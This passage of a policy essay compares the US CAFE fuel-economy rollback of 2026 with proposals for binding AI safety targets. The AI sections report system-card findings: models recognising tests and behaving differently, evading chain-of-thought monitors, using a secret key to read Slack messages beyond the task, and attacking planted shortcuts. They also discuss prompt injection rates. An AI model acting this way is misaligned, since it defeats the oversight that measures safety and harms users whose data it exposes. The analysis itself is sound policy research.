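In 2024 Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, paid $190.7 million for missing the standards, according to Claims Journal's *US Declares Biden Fuel Economy Rules Exceeded Legal Authority* (2025). In June 2025 Senate Republicans led by Ted Cruz proposed ending such fines, and Congress ended them in July through a budget reconciliation bill. The Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority, but its provisions have to concern taxes or spending. That is probably why Congress ended the fines but did not change the standards.

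At the earlier rate of $14 per tenth of a mile per gallon, a company that fell 5 mpg short owed $700 a car. Now it owes nothing, though it still breaks the law. Detroit's companies may still fear lawsuits and damage to their reputations. But the luxury carmakers that used to treat fines as a business expense no longer have any reason to save fuel to meet CAFE standards.

Congress also eliminated most of the value of compliance credits. Companies won't pay much more for a credit than the fine it lets them avoid. A carmaker that beat the standard by 5 mpg on 100,000 cars earned 5 million credits. At $14 each, these were worth up to $70 million to a rival facing a fine.

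### May NHTSA count electric cars?

The law forbids NHTSA to consider the fuel economy of electric cars when it decides what is "maximum feasible". The agency must also treat plug-in hybrids as if they ran only on gasoline or diesel. In January 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy ordered it to rescind the Biden-era standards. In June NHTSA (2025) issued an interpretive rule, which explains how an agency reads a law but does not itself change a standard. The agency concluded that the Biden administration had broken the ban on considering electric cars' fuel economy.

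NHTSA had earlier read the ban more narrowly. It accepted that it could not assume companies would build electric cars to meet a new standard, but its forecasts included the electric cars it expected them to sell anyway because of demand and state rules. Claims Journal reports that the Trump administration objected that counting these cars raised the level that could count as maximum feasible.

Counting electric cars makes a large difference to the standard. Suppose a company sells 80 gasoline cars that get 35 mpg and 20 electric cars rated at 100 mpg, for a harmonic average of 40.2 mpg. If NHTSA counts the electric cars, it can set a standard of 40.2 mpg without requiring the company to improve its gasoline cars. But a rival that sells only 35-mpg gasoline cars would have to raise its mileage by 15 percent. Carmakers complained to NHTSA in 2023 that its proposed standards were "improperly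 predicated" on alternative-fuel vehicles, and their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, repeated the comment in its *Automaker Statement on CAFE Interpretive Rule* (2025).

If NHTSA ignores the electric cars, it sets the standard at 35 mpg. But electric cars still earn credit toward compliance, according to the agency's proposal as quoted by S&P Global, so the company could let its gasoline cars slip to about 30 mpg and still comply.

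The Trump administration's reading fits the law's wording better, since the law makes no exception for electric cars that companies would sell anyway. It also fits the history, because the ban goes back to the 1988 law that created the ethanol credit, which would have been worth little if NHTSA could raise the standard whenever companies used it. The Biden administration's reading better fits the purpose of saving fuel, because it keeps companies from using electric cars to offset less efficient gasoline ones. Even on that reading, NHTSA had grounds for some reduction by 2026. Companies would probably sell fewer electric cars because Congress had ended the tax credit for buyers and revoked the waivers that let California set its own pollution rules.

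Duffy called the 2024 rule an "illegal mandate" to build electric cars. *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over eased vehicle fuel economy rules* (St. John, 2026) points out that it contained no such requirement. It was a performance standard like the others, though a company could hardly have met it with ordinary gasoline cars. Strong hybrids averaged 35.5 mpg in real driving in 2024, which is roughly 48 to 51 mpg in the CAFE test, so a company without electric cars would have had to sell almost only strong hybrids. By a rough calculation, a fleet of one-quarter electric cars, one-half strong hybrids and one-quarter ordinary gasoline vehicles would also average about 50 mpg. In 2025 the actual shares of electric cars and strong hybrids were about 10 and 14 percent.

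### What the 2026 rule changed

The rule covers ten model years in two blocks of five. Companies had already built most of the vehicles in the first block, so the practical effect should begin with the 2028 models, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, which is November 30, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Ditches EV Dreams for Crappier Gas Mileage by 2031* (2026).

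Environmental groups say in Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback* (2026) that automakers could meet the 2031 target of 34.9 mpg with a less efficient fleet than they sold in 2024. EPA's figures support this. New vehicles averaged 27.2 mpg in real driving in 2024, which corresponds to about 36.6 mpg in the CAFE test, or about 34.5 mpg without plug-in vehicles. The rule therefore requires almost no improvement from gasoline vehicles over seven years, and its 2031 target is slightly below the 35 mpg that Congress required by 2020. Roll Call, however, describes the target as a modest increase on a 2024 average of about 30.1 mpg.

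The number is so low partly because NHTSA's December 2025 proposal disregarded electric cars, credits, and the adjustments for efficient air conditioning and other devices whose savings the laboratory test doesn't measure.

The final rule also changes which vehicles count as cars and which as light trucks, starting in 2030, two years later than NHTSA proposed. The Department of Transportation argued that the old definitions led companies to add equipment just to qualify a vehicle as a truck, and discouraged them from making hatchbacks and wagons, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers* (2026). Critics of the truck loophole had made the same point for decades. The new definitions would save more fuel if the standard were stricter.

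NHTSA had also proposed to end credit trading between companies from the 2028 model year, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explained in *NHTSA Proposes Overhaul of Fuel Economy Standards* (2025). In its summary of the final rule, NHTSA mentions only amendments to vehicle classification and "other compliance pathways", but Dobler (2026), in *US-Verbrauchsstandards gesenkt*, an article on a German business site, reports that the rule does end trading. Without trading, if a later administration raised the standards, the same fuel saving would cost more.

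### Cheaper cars or cheaper driving?

The government argues that efficient cars cost too much to buy. The U.S. Department of Transportation estimates in *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative* that the rule will take $1,300 off the price of the average new vehicle and save Americans $138 billion over five years. It also expects people to replace old cars with safer new ones, which would save 1,900 lives and prevent more than 300,000 serious injuries. And it argues that companies will be free to build what people want to buy.

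Critics respond that NHTSA itself estimates, in its regulatory analysis, that the average buyer will spend about $1,600 more on fuel over the vehicle's life. If NHTSA had already discounted that figure, the extra fuel spending exceeds the $1,300 saving by $300. If the figure is a simple total spread evenly over 14 years, it is worth about $1,290 today at a discount rate of 3 percent, and the buyer roughly breaks even. At 7 percent it is worth about $1,000, and the buyer gains $300. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, adds that the loss would be greater at current gasoline prices, and a lasting price of $4.50 would probably leave the buyer worse off under any of these assumptions.

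The $138 billion is hard to reconcile with the $1,300 per vehicle. Even if Americans bought 17.5 million vehicles a year, as they did in 2015, saving $1,300 on each would total $114 billion over five years. The larger figure must include something other than lower sticker prices.

Experts also told St. John that looser standards don't necessarily lower car prices or raise sales, and the claim about lives depends on both. The average new vehicle cost $49,855 in July 2026, so $1,300 is a cut of 2.6 percent. By the estimate Greene cites, this would raise total sales by about 2.6 percent if companies passed on the whole saving. Some buyers would also notice that the cheaper car burns more gasoline. A modest safety gain is plausible, but saving 1,900 lives seems to require everything to go as the department hopes.

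According to the Center for Biological Diversity, NHTSA expects the rule to increase fuel use by more than 121 billion gallons through 2050. This increase, spread over about 24 years, is somewhat less than Americans burn in one year. Burning that fuel would release about 1.1 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide, causing roughly $200 billion in damage at the $190 a ton that EPA used in 2023. Oregon's attorney general puts the extra cost to drivers at nearly $220 billion (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Stop Trump Administration*).

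Critics also say the rule will make American carmakers less competitive. Sue Helper, an auto-industry economist at Case Western Reserve University, told NPR that it will give them "less practice" in making the cars that the rest of the world will want. Chrysler made a similar argument about efficient cars in 1985. Companies that sell in Europe or China must already meet the rules there, so the risk is greatest for those that earn most of their money from American pickups and SUVs.

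### The rule in court

Five groups sued in a federal appeals court on October 2, 2026: the Center for Biological Diversity, the Conservation Law Foundation, the Environmental Defense Fund, Public Citizen and the Sierra Club. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced the same day that a coalition of 26 states, counties and cities had filed its own challenge (*Attorney General Ellison files lawsuit challenging Trump Administration’s illegal rollback*, 2026).

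Public Citizen lost its case over the 1986 standard because the D.C. Circuit let NHTSA decide how to balance the four factors. That precedent favours the agency again, and so does the wording of the ban on considering electric cars. But since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to decide what an unclear law means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation. The challengers' best argument may be that a standard below what companies already achieve cannot be the "maximum feasible" one. The D.C. Circuit's 1986 warning against giving too much weight to what buyers want supports that argument.

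Even if the challengers win, companies that miss the restored standards will owe no fine unless Congress brings it back. For this reason, experts quoted in Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* describe the standards as seemingly inconsequential. The case still matters because a win would let later administrations start from 50.4 mpg instead of 34.9.

EPA's greenhouse-gas standards used to limit gasoline use independently of CAFE. The agency's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) repealed them for both cars and heavy trucks, on the ground that the best reading of the Clean Air Act supported repeal. The legal challenge was still pending in November.

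### Where the carmakers stood

Most large carmakers supported the Obama administration's rules in 2009–12, when they had little choice and wanted a single national standard. After Trump's election in 2016, they asked for a new review. They wanted smaller increases, but many feared that a freeze would start a long fight with California.

The industry then split. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to cut their cars' emissions by 3.7 percent a year, more than twice the rate in the 2020 federal rule. GM, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the federal government against California in court that October. GM withdrew in November 2020, shortly after Biden won the election.

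The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, shifted similarly. It criticized NHTSA's proposed standards in 2023 but broadly supported the milder final rule in June 2024, according to The Hill. Its president, John Bozzella, argued then that the fines first proposed would have diverted money needed for the switch to electric cars. In September 2026 Bozzella praised the cut, saying the 2024 standards had "effectively required" a switch that customers did not want.

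This was partly political, since a company gains little by quarrelling with the administration that regulates it. Electric cars had also become harder to sell without the tax credit. Throughout, the companies wanted standards they could meet at low cost, and they preferred a single standard.

### Why comply early?

A regulation is time-inconsistent if the government benefits from announcing it but would rather not enforce it when the deadline comes. Andrew Kleit, who later estimated that CAFE cost far more than a fuel tax, examined this problem in a 1992 article, *Enforcing Time-Inconsistent Regulations*. Before the deadline, the government wants companies to believe it will enforce the target so that they will invest. If they haven't invested by the deadline, enforcement means lost sales and jobs, so the government is tempted to relent.

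A company that expects this has to weigh the cost of preparing against the chance that the standard will survive. Let c be the cost per car of complying that buyers won't repay, L the loss per car if the standard stands and the company isn't ready, and p the probability that it stands. Early investment pays only if

c < p × L

Suppose the technology costs $400 a car, and without it the company would miss the standard by 5 mpg and owe $700 a car. The company should invest only if it thinks the standard has at least a 57 percent chance of surviving. With the fine at zero, the company risks only lawsuits and bad publicity by missing the standard, so the investment may not be justified even if the standard is certain to survive.

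The chance of a cut also depends on what the companies do. If GM and Ford are both unready, a strict standard threatens a large part of the industry, and a cut becomes more likely. If both are ready, enforcing the standard does little harm. Expecting either a cut or enforcement can therefore be self-fulfilling, because it affects whether the companies prepare. A small company can't influence the outcome this way, and one that prepares while its larger rivals wait can lose its investment, as Chrysler complained in 1985. The D.C. Circuit tried to limit the problem in 1988 by accepting relief only for companies that had made serious plans to comply.

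That safeguard does not help when a new administration wants a different standard. NHTSA issued new rules in 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026, but a company usually redesigns an engine only every seven to ten years, so a single design can face several different standards. For the 2026 model year, NHTSA raised the required average from about 40 mpg to 49, then cut it to roughly 35 or less after most of those cars had been built.

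The reversals hurt companies that had planned for strict rules. Tesla had earned billions of dollars by selling various regulatory credits to other carmakers, and its shares fell after the September announcement. GM took a $1.6 billion charge in October 2025 as it cut back its plans for electric cars, and named weaker emission rules and the end of the tax credit among the reasons. In December Ford announced charges of about $19.5 billion, mostly for similar cutbacks. The rule changes can't explain all of these losses, because both companies had also overestimated demand.

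Toyota had less to lose because it had put much of its effort into hybrids, which sold well under both strict and loose standards and became more attractive as gasoline approached $4.50 a gallon. Uncertainty about the rules most discourages investment in technologies that would not pay for themselves without those rules.

A government sometimes needs to lower a standard. Some adjustment was reasonable for both the 2012 plans, which assumed that two-thirds of new vehicles would be cars, and the 2024 rule, which relied on electric-car sales that Congress later made less likely. For heavy commercial trucks, Congress balanced flexibility with stability in EISA by requiring NHTSA to give companies four model years' notice of a new standard and then leave it unchanged for three (NHTSA, 2026). Makers of cars and light trucks get only 18 months' notice of a tougher standard and have no assurance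 that it will last.

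## What does the record suggest for binding AI safety targets?

A binding AI safety target would require developers to reach a level of safety set by law, by a certain date or before releasing a model, even though nobody has proven a method that reaches it. The CAFE record suggests such a target could make companies adopt known safety methods sooner and more widely. It gives much less reason to think a regulator could tell whether a model had met the target, because safety is far harder to measure than miles per gallon.

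### What the law requires now

Three of the main laws on advanced AI decide which models to cover by counting the arithmetic operations a company used to train them.

| Law | Models covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, presumed risky above 10^25 operations | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect models from theft | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
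| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and on critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

None of the AI safety laws in California, the EU and New York contains a number comparable to CAFE's 27.5 mpg. In California, each company writes its own framework and decides what counts as safe enough. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring companies to reduce serious risks, but it doesn't specify how much risk may remain. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed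 that ban.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to set binding standards, test models before release, and follow a defined procedure when it stops one. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It also says each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments over the past two years.

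The federal government has already stopped some releases without such a procedure. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted the most capable models from the AI company Anthropic and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own. ARI (2026) complained in August that the government was regularly blocking releases on "unspecified criteria".

### Test scores and real behaviour

EPA's laboratory test overstates real mileage by about a third, but anyone can check this by driving a car and measuring the fuel it uses. Researchers also helped expose Volkswagen's cheating by measuring exhaust on the road. The company had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleaner during it.

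An AI safety test samples a model's behaviour in situations the test's designers thought of. The harms that matter most may be rare or may not have happened yet. A test score is therefore a proxy for safety, and a model's score can improve without the model becoming safer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model in September 2026, shows how much such tests have advanced. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and simulated how GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have continued them. An automated monitor then looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission. It flagged 34 tasks for Astra (0.063 percent) and 73 for Sol (0.135 percent).

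The comparison is only as reliable as the monitor, which judged each model partly by its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.

There is a further problem, called evaluation awareness. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, and misbehaves at a rate *f* the rest of the time, then

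measured rate = (1 − a) × f

Dividing the measured rate by (1 − a) gives the true rate. For Astra that is 0.063 ÷ 0.904 = 0.070 percent, and for Sol it is 0.135 ÷ 0.972 = 0.139 percent. Astra still misbehaves about half as often as Sol. OpenAI reached a similar result by leaving out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test.

But a model might recognise a test without writing that it has. If Astra had recognised 53 percent of the tests and Sol none, their true rates would be the same. That much hidden awareness seems unlikely here, because the simulations were fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked Sol to tell the real record of a task from a simulated one, it chose wrongly 42.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Still, Sol is the older model, and Astra may notice things that Sol misses.

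The next release made this harder to rule out. The highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026), as reproduced by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes that later versions will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. That goes beyond the evidence, but the trend is a problem for any law that would rely on test scores.

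A legal pass mark could make AI safety tests less reliable. CAFE gave carmakers more reason to save fuel at the speeds and temperatures in EPA's test than on a hot highway. An AI developer that must pass a known test before it can sell a model will adjust its training until the model passes, and some of those adjustments may teach the model to recognise the test. This could happen without any engineer intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to detect emissions tests.

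### How many tests would be enough?

Perfect scores also offer only limited reassurance. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking problems and planted a shortcut in the surrounding system that a well-behaved model should leave alone. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4 percent of attempts, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that zero failures don't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

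If a model fails each test with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures a day for a model that does a million tasks a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure, all of which would have to resemble real use.

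The main objection to a numerical limit on AI risk, such as a maximum yearly probability of a catastrophe, is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably enough to base decisions mainly on it. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued this in a 2024 paper, though they considered such limits sound in principle. They suggested using the limits to help choose thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which are easier to test.

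Capabilities are not easy to test either. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role that governments and companies expected of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

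Outside evaluators depend on the companies for access, too. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the information could speed up other developers, is understandable. But a carmaker can't keep its mileage secret, because EPA runs the test programme and anyone can buy a car and test it.

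### A limit based on training loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki, 2026). Companies could compare their figures, and a lower one means better prediction and usually a more capable model. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until they reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity, a logarithmic version of the measure, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

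Even this number needs a definition as careful as the harmonic average in EPCA. Models read text in short pieces called tokens, and companies split text differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error, or loss, of 900. The first model splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the second into 1,400, so their average losses per token are 0.72 and 0.64. Only the second company would have to stop under a rule that set a minimum of 0.70.

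*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive rule would make Anthropic's look closer to the limit. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and they are right, since dividing by the number of characters instead would work. The companies would also need a shared test text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) notes that OpenAI measured its models on its own private code.

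Gaming is a more serious worry. In a reply to the post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a company could easily worsen a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. The limit would also leave out everything companies do to a model after this first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) makes a related point for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

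Perplexity also measures capability, not safety. A regulator could use it to decide when a safety requirement should start to apply, much as a truck's weight determines which rules it falls under, but not to check whether the developer had met the requirement.

### Known methods and missing ones

Congress could demand 20 mpg by 1980 with some confidence because engineers already knew how to build lighter cars with smaller engines. AI developers have partial methods for meeting safety targets. The table gives OpenAI's results for AI agents on realistic workplace tasks that OpenAI designed to provoke mistakes. The confirmation policy is a set of instructions that tells the model when to ask the user before acting.

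| Share of tasks with a bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind, without confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any kind, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

For the older model, just adding the policy removed more than half of the bad outcomes. A rule requiring every developer to reach a similar level would mostly spread known methods, as CAFE did. So would a rule on defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of these attacks in OpenAI's main test, up from 96.23 percent for the previous model, so the attacks succeeded about one-eighteenth as often.

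No comparable method exists for ensuring that a very capable model behaves well in situations unlike its tests, or for reliably detecting when it hides what it is doing. In the terms used earlier for the 1975 target, this is closer to a missing invention than to a shortage of factories. OpenAI said in September that the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). A target that covers such problems would resemble CAFE less than the Clean Air Act of 1970, whose final deadlines the government had to postpone.

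### Time to comply

Congress gave carmakers almost ten years to meet its fuel-economy target, long enough to redesign most of their models once. By contrast, OpenAI released the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart. At that pace, a company would release about 24 models in five years, and about seven in 18 months, the notice NHTSA must give before tightening a standard.

Short development cycles make it easier to comply, because a company can put a new safety method into its next model within months without rebuilding a factory, but they also make it harder to choose the right target. Cotra and Denain calculate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A regulator who had projected the earlier trend would have expected the models to take seven years to improve as much as they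 now do in one. NHTSA's forecasts of gasoline prices and hybrid sales were poor, but they rarely went wrong that quickly.

### A few large companies

A handful of companies do most of the work on the largest AI models, which makes it easier for a regulator to watch them. But a standard can be harder to enforce when a few companies make up much of an industry. When GM and Ford both fell behind the CAFE standard, NHTSA lowered it for everyone, since enforcing it would have threatened much of the industry.

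Regulators could also come under pressure to relax an AI safety target if two of the three leading developers missed it together. Customers would want the new models, and officials would worry about falling behind other countries. If the regulator gave in, a developer that had delayed its own model to comply would be in the same position as Chrysler in 1985, when it had met the fuel-economy standard and regulators relaxed it for GM and Ford. A regulator could reduce this risk by deciding in advance what a company must have done to qualify for relief. The D.C. Circuit applied a similar condition when it accepted relief only for carmakers that had made serious plans to comply.

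### What a violation would cost

Under CAFE, a carmaker could calculate its fine exactly, and some luxury brands treated it as a business expense. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be even easier to absorb. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in less than an hour. The EU's maximum fine for the same company is $300 million, or 11 days of revenue.

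If a new model will bring in a tenth of that company's revenue, a one-month delay would lose it about $83 million in sales. If the company considered only money, it would accept a $1 million fine to avoid the delay, but not a $300 million fine that it expected the EU to impose in full. Regulators can choose a smaller fine, though, and the European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

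### Would the target survive an election?

NHTSA has rewritten its standards four times since 2020, and AI policy has been no steadier. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that OpenAI called for the government to license powerful models in 2023. The federal government later opposed the states' attempts to regulate them, but by the summer of 2026 it was holding back model releases itself.

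Some advocates would avoid the problem by offering rewards. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* proposes tax credits and government purchasing preferences for safer AI, which no senator would have to defend as a restriction on American companies. Such incentives would be easier to pass, but they might be no harder to repeal. Congress ended the tax credit for electric cars in 2025, around the time it cut CAFE fines to zero.

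A target is easier to reverse when it relies on one agency's judgement. Congress wrote a 27.5 mpg standard into the statute but let NHTSA lower it to 26.0, and the agency soon did. An AI law would be more durable if it put the minimum in the statute and required new evidence before anyone could lower it, but a fixed target would also be harder to correct if it turned out to measure the wrong thing.

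### Which models should the rules cover?

The laws' compute thresholds share a weakness with the light-truck category, which came to include many family vehicles. Legislators chose 10^26 operations to cover the most capable models, and for a time computing power was a reasonable guide to which models those were.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese-language news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). He clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). California's law also counts those stages, so most of the year's Claude models appear to fall outside its definition of a frontier model.

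Anthropic is probably still covered by the law. A company needs only one model above the threshold to count as a frontier developer, and Vladimir Nesov guesses that the largest Claude models exceeded it. But the duty to report on a new model applies only to models above the threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it would cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that California's would not. McCandlish added that many models had used far less than 10^26 operations, but that doesn't establish whether any also fell below the EU threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its abilities.

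More efficient training makes any fixed compute threshold less useful over time. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and the number of operations needed to train an equally dangerous model falls by two-thirds each year. After one year, a developer needs 10^26 operations, exactly the California threshold. After two years the number is about 3.3 × 10^25, and after three it is about 1.1 × 10^25. Soon afterwards it drops below the EU's threshold as well.

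Carmakers had to redesign vehicles to qualify them as trucks, whereas an AI developer only has to become more efficient, which it wants to do anyway. The gap in coverage would therefore open even if every company acted in good faith.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models, which would avoid this problem. A company would have the same duties for all of its models, however little it spent training them. This approach would have covered the efficient Claude models, but it would miss a small company that built a dangerous model at low cost. A law could test both the developer and the model, and add a third test for any model that shows a listed dangerous ability.

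The definitions also have to be hard for companies to get around. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced this problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* when they tried to define which uses of computing power a limit on AI progress should count. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let companies relabel work that makes models more capable. NHTSA took the opposite approach with minivans, and the exception eventually covered much of the market.

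### Where the comparison breaks down

Under a fleet average, the fuel saved by efficient cars offsets the extra fuel burned by inefficient ones. AI models don't offset each other this way. If one of a company's ten models helps someone release a deadly virus, the nine harmless ones don't reduce the damage. An AI target would therefore have to apply to each model. That would rule out averaging and most uses of credits, the features that made CAFE cheap and flexible.

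The same problem arises within one model. Astra's rate of 0.063 percent is an average over thousands of ordinary tasks. In one of the flagged cases, the user asked it only to investigate duplicate notifications, but it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. A few incidents like that may be acceptable, but a single much worse one might not be, and the average is little help in estimating how likely that is.

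A carmaker can also make up for a missed mileage target by saving more fuel in another year, and the carbon dioxide from one year's shortfall adds only a tiny amount to the total. But once somebody has copied an AI model's files, the developer can't get them back, and releasing a safer model the following year doesn't undo harm already done with the old one.

Unlike cars, which do no harm until someone drives them, AI models can cause trouble before release. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after earlier models, working on a hacking test, affected the AI platform Hugging Face. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for government approval before release, says a company might evade such a rule by, for example, using a model secretly in-house or releasing a different model from the one that regulators approved.

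### The case for setting targets early

For two decades without a rising standard, carmakers used most of their technical progress to increase power and size. AI developers have a similar choice between safety and capability, and buyers can see capability much more easily. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models were its most capable yet at cybersecurity, but scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model follows its instructions and stays within its limits. One pair of releases proves little, especially since GPT-6 Astra had improved a great deal on those tests without a legal target, but nothing obliges a company to repeat that improvement.

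A binding target can also make investing in safety less risky for each company, because its competitors have to invest too. Greene made this argument about CAFE and fuel economy. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model. In the model, one company builds a general-purpose AI and chooses its safety and performance, and other companies adapt it for particular uses. Strong standards for both kinds of company can leave all of them better off than no regulation, because each can count on the others to invest.

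In the same model, weak rules that apply only to the companies adapting the AI can reduce safety, probably because the AI's developer leaves the safety work to them. This result isn't based on data from real companies, but it gives a reason to regulate developers themselves and to avoid token standards.

Industry warnings also deserve some scepticism. Chrysler and GM executives wrongly predicted that CAFE would leave Americans with only small cars. Companies usually know what a target would cost to meet with today's methods, but they are worse at predicting how cheap those methods will become once everyone needs them.

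### The case for waiting

The best reason to delay binding targets is that a regulator might commit to the wrong measure. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) sorts technologies by how well people understand them, from "art" through "craft" to "science". A performance standard works for a mature technology with accepted ways of measuring it, but it may amount to no regulation at all for one that is still an art, since companies can satisfy the measure without achieving its purpose. Evaluation awareness makes this a practical concern for AI, because a model that recognizes it is being tested may behave differently in use.

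An alternative is the safety case, a structured argument in which a developer presents evidence that its system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) compares this with specific rules, which might lock in poor practices and give developers no reason to go beyond them. A safety case requires developers, who know more about their systems than regulators do, to work out what is adequate. But a reviewer's judgement is subjective, so a bad case might pass or a favoured company might get an easier review. NHTSA's "maximum feasible" test was also flexible but depended on subjective judgement.

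Early rules could also favour companies that are already large. A compliance programme costing $20 million a year takes 0.2 percent of the revenue of a $10 billion company and 20 percent of that of a $100 million one. EPCA let small carmakers apply for a lower standard, and California exempts AI developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties. Such relief is easier to justify for carmakers, because a small carmaker's vehicles can't burn much of the nation's gasoline, whereas a small AI developer might build a very dangerous model.

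Finally, a strict rule might push development abroad. CAFE largely avoided this because it applied to every car sold in America, wherever the company built it. The EU's AI rules likewise apply to foreign companies that offer models there. But a rule about sales doesn't cover a model that a foreign company uses only internally. Lower training costs also make secret projects easier, as another reply to backslashN points out, so even an international agreement to monitor large computing centres might miss some. This is a stronger reason for countries to coordinate than to delay, since waiting won't make such projects easier to find.

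### Three ways to write the target

| Design | CAFE or related precedent | Main advantage | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | 27.5 mpg for cars, 1990–2010 | Simple, and companies can plan for it | Goes out of date as models improve |
| Rising schedule | 18 mpg in 1978 to 27.5 in 1985 | Keeps safety improving, with early warning if the target is too high | Needs a measure that stays valid for years |
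| No release until the target is met | Pollution limits for each new car | Doesn't accept a fine in place of safety | Needs a test that regulators can trust |

A fixed standard would suit a well-understood precaution, such as resistance to prompt injection or encryption of a model's files. But companies that already met it would have no further reason to improve, like the carmakers whose fleets passed 27.5 mpg. A fixed standard for AI could also become weaker as use grows. A failure rate of one in 10,000 means 100 failures a day for a model that performs a million tasks a day, and 10,000 failures a day at a hundred million tasks.

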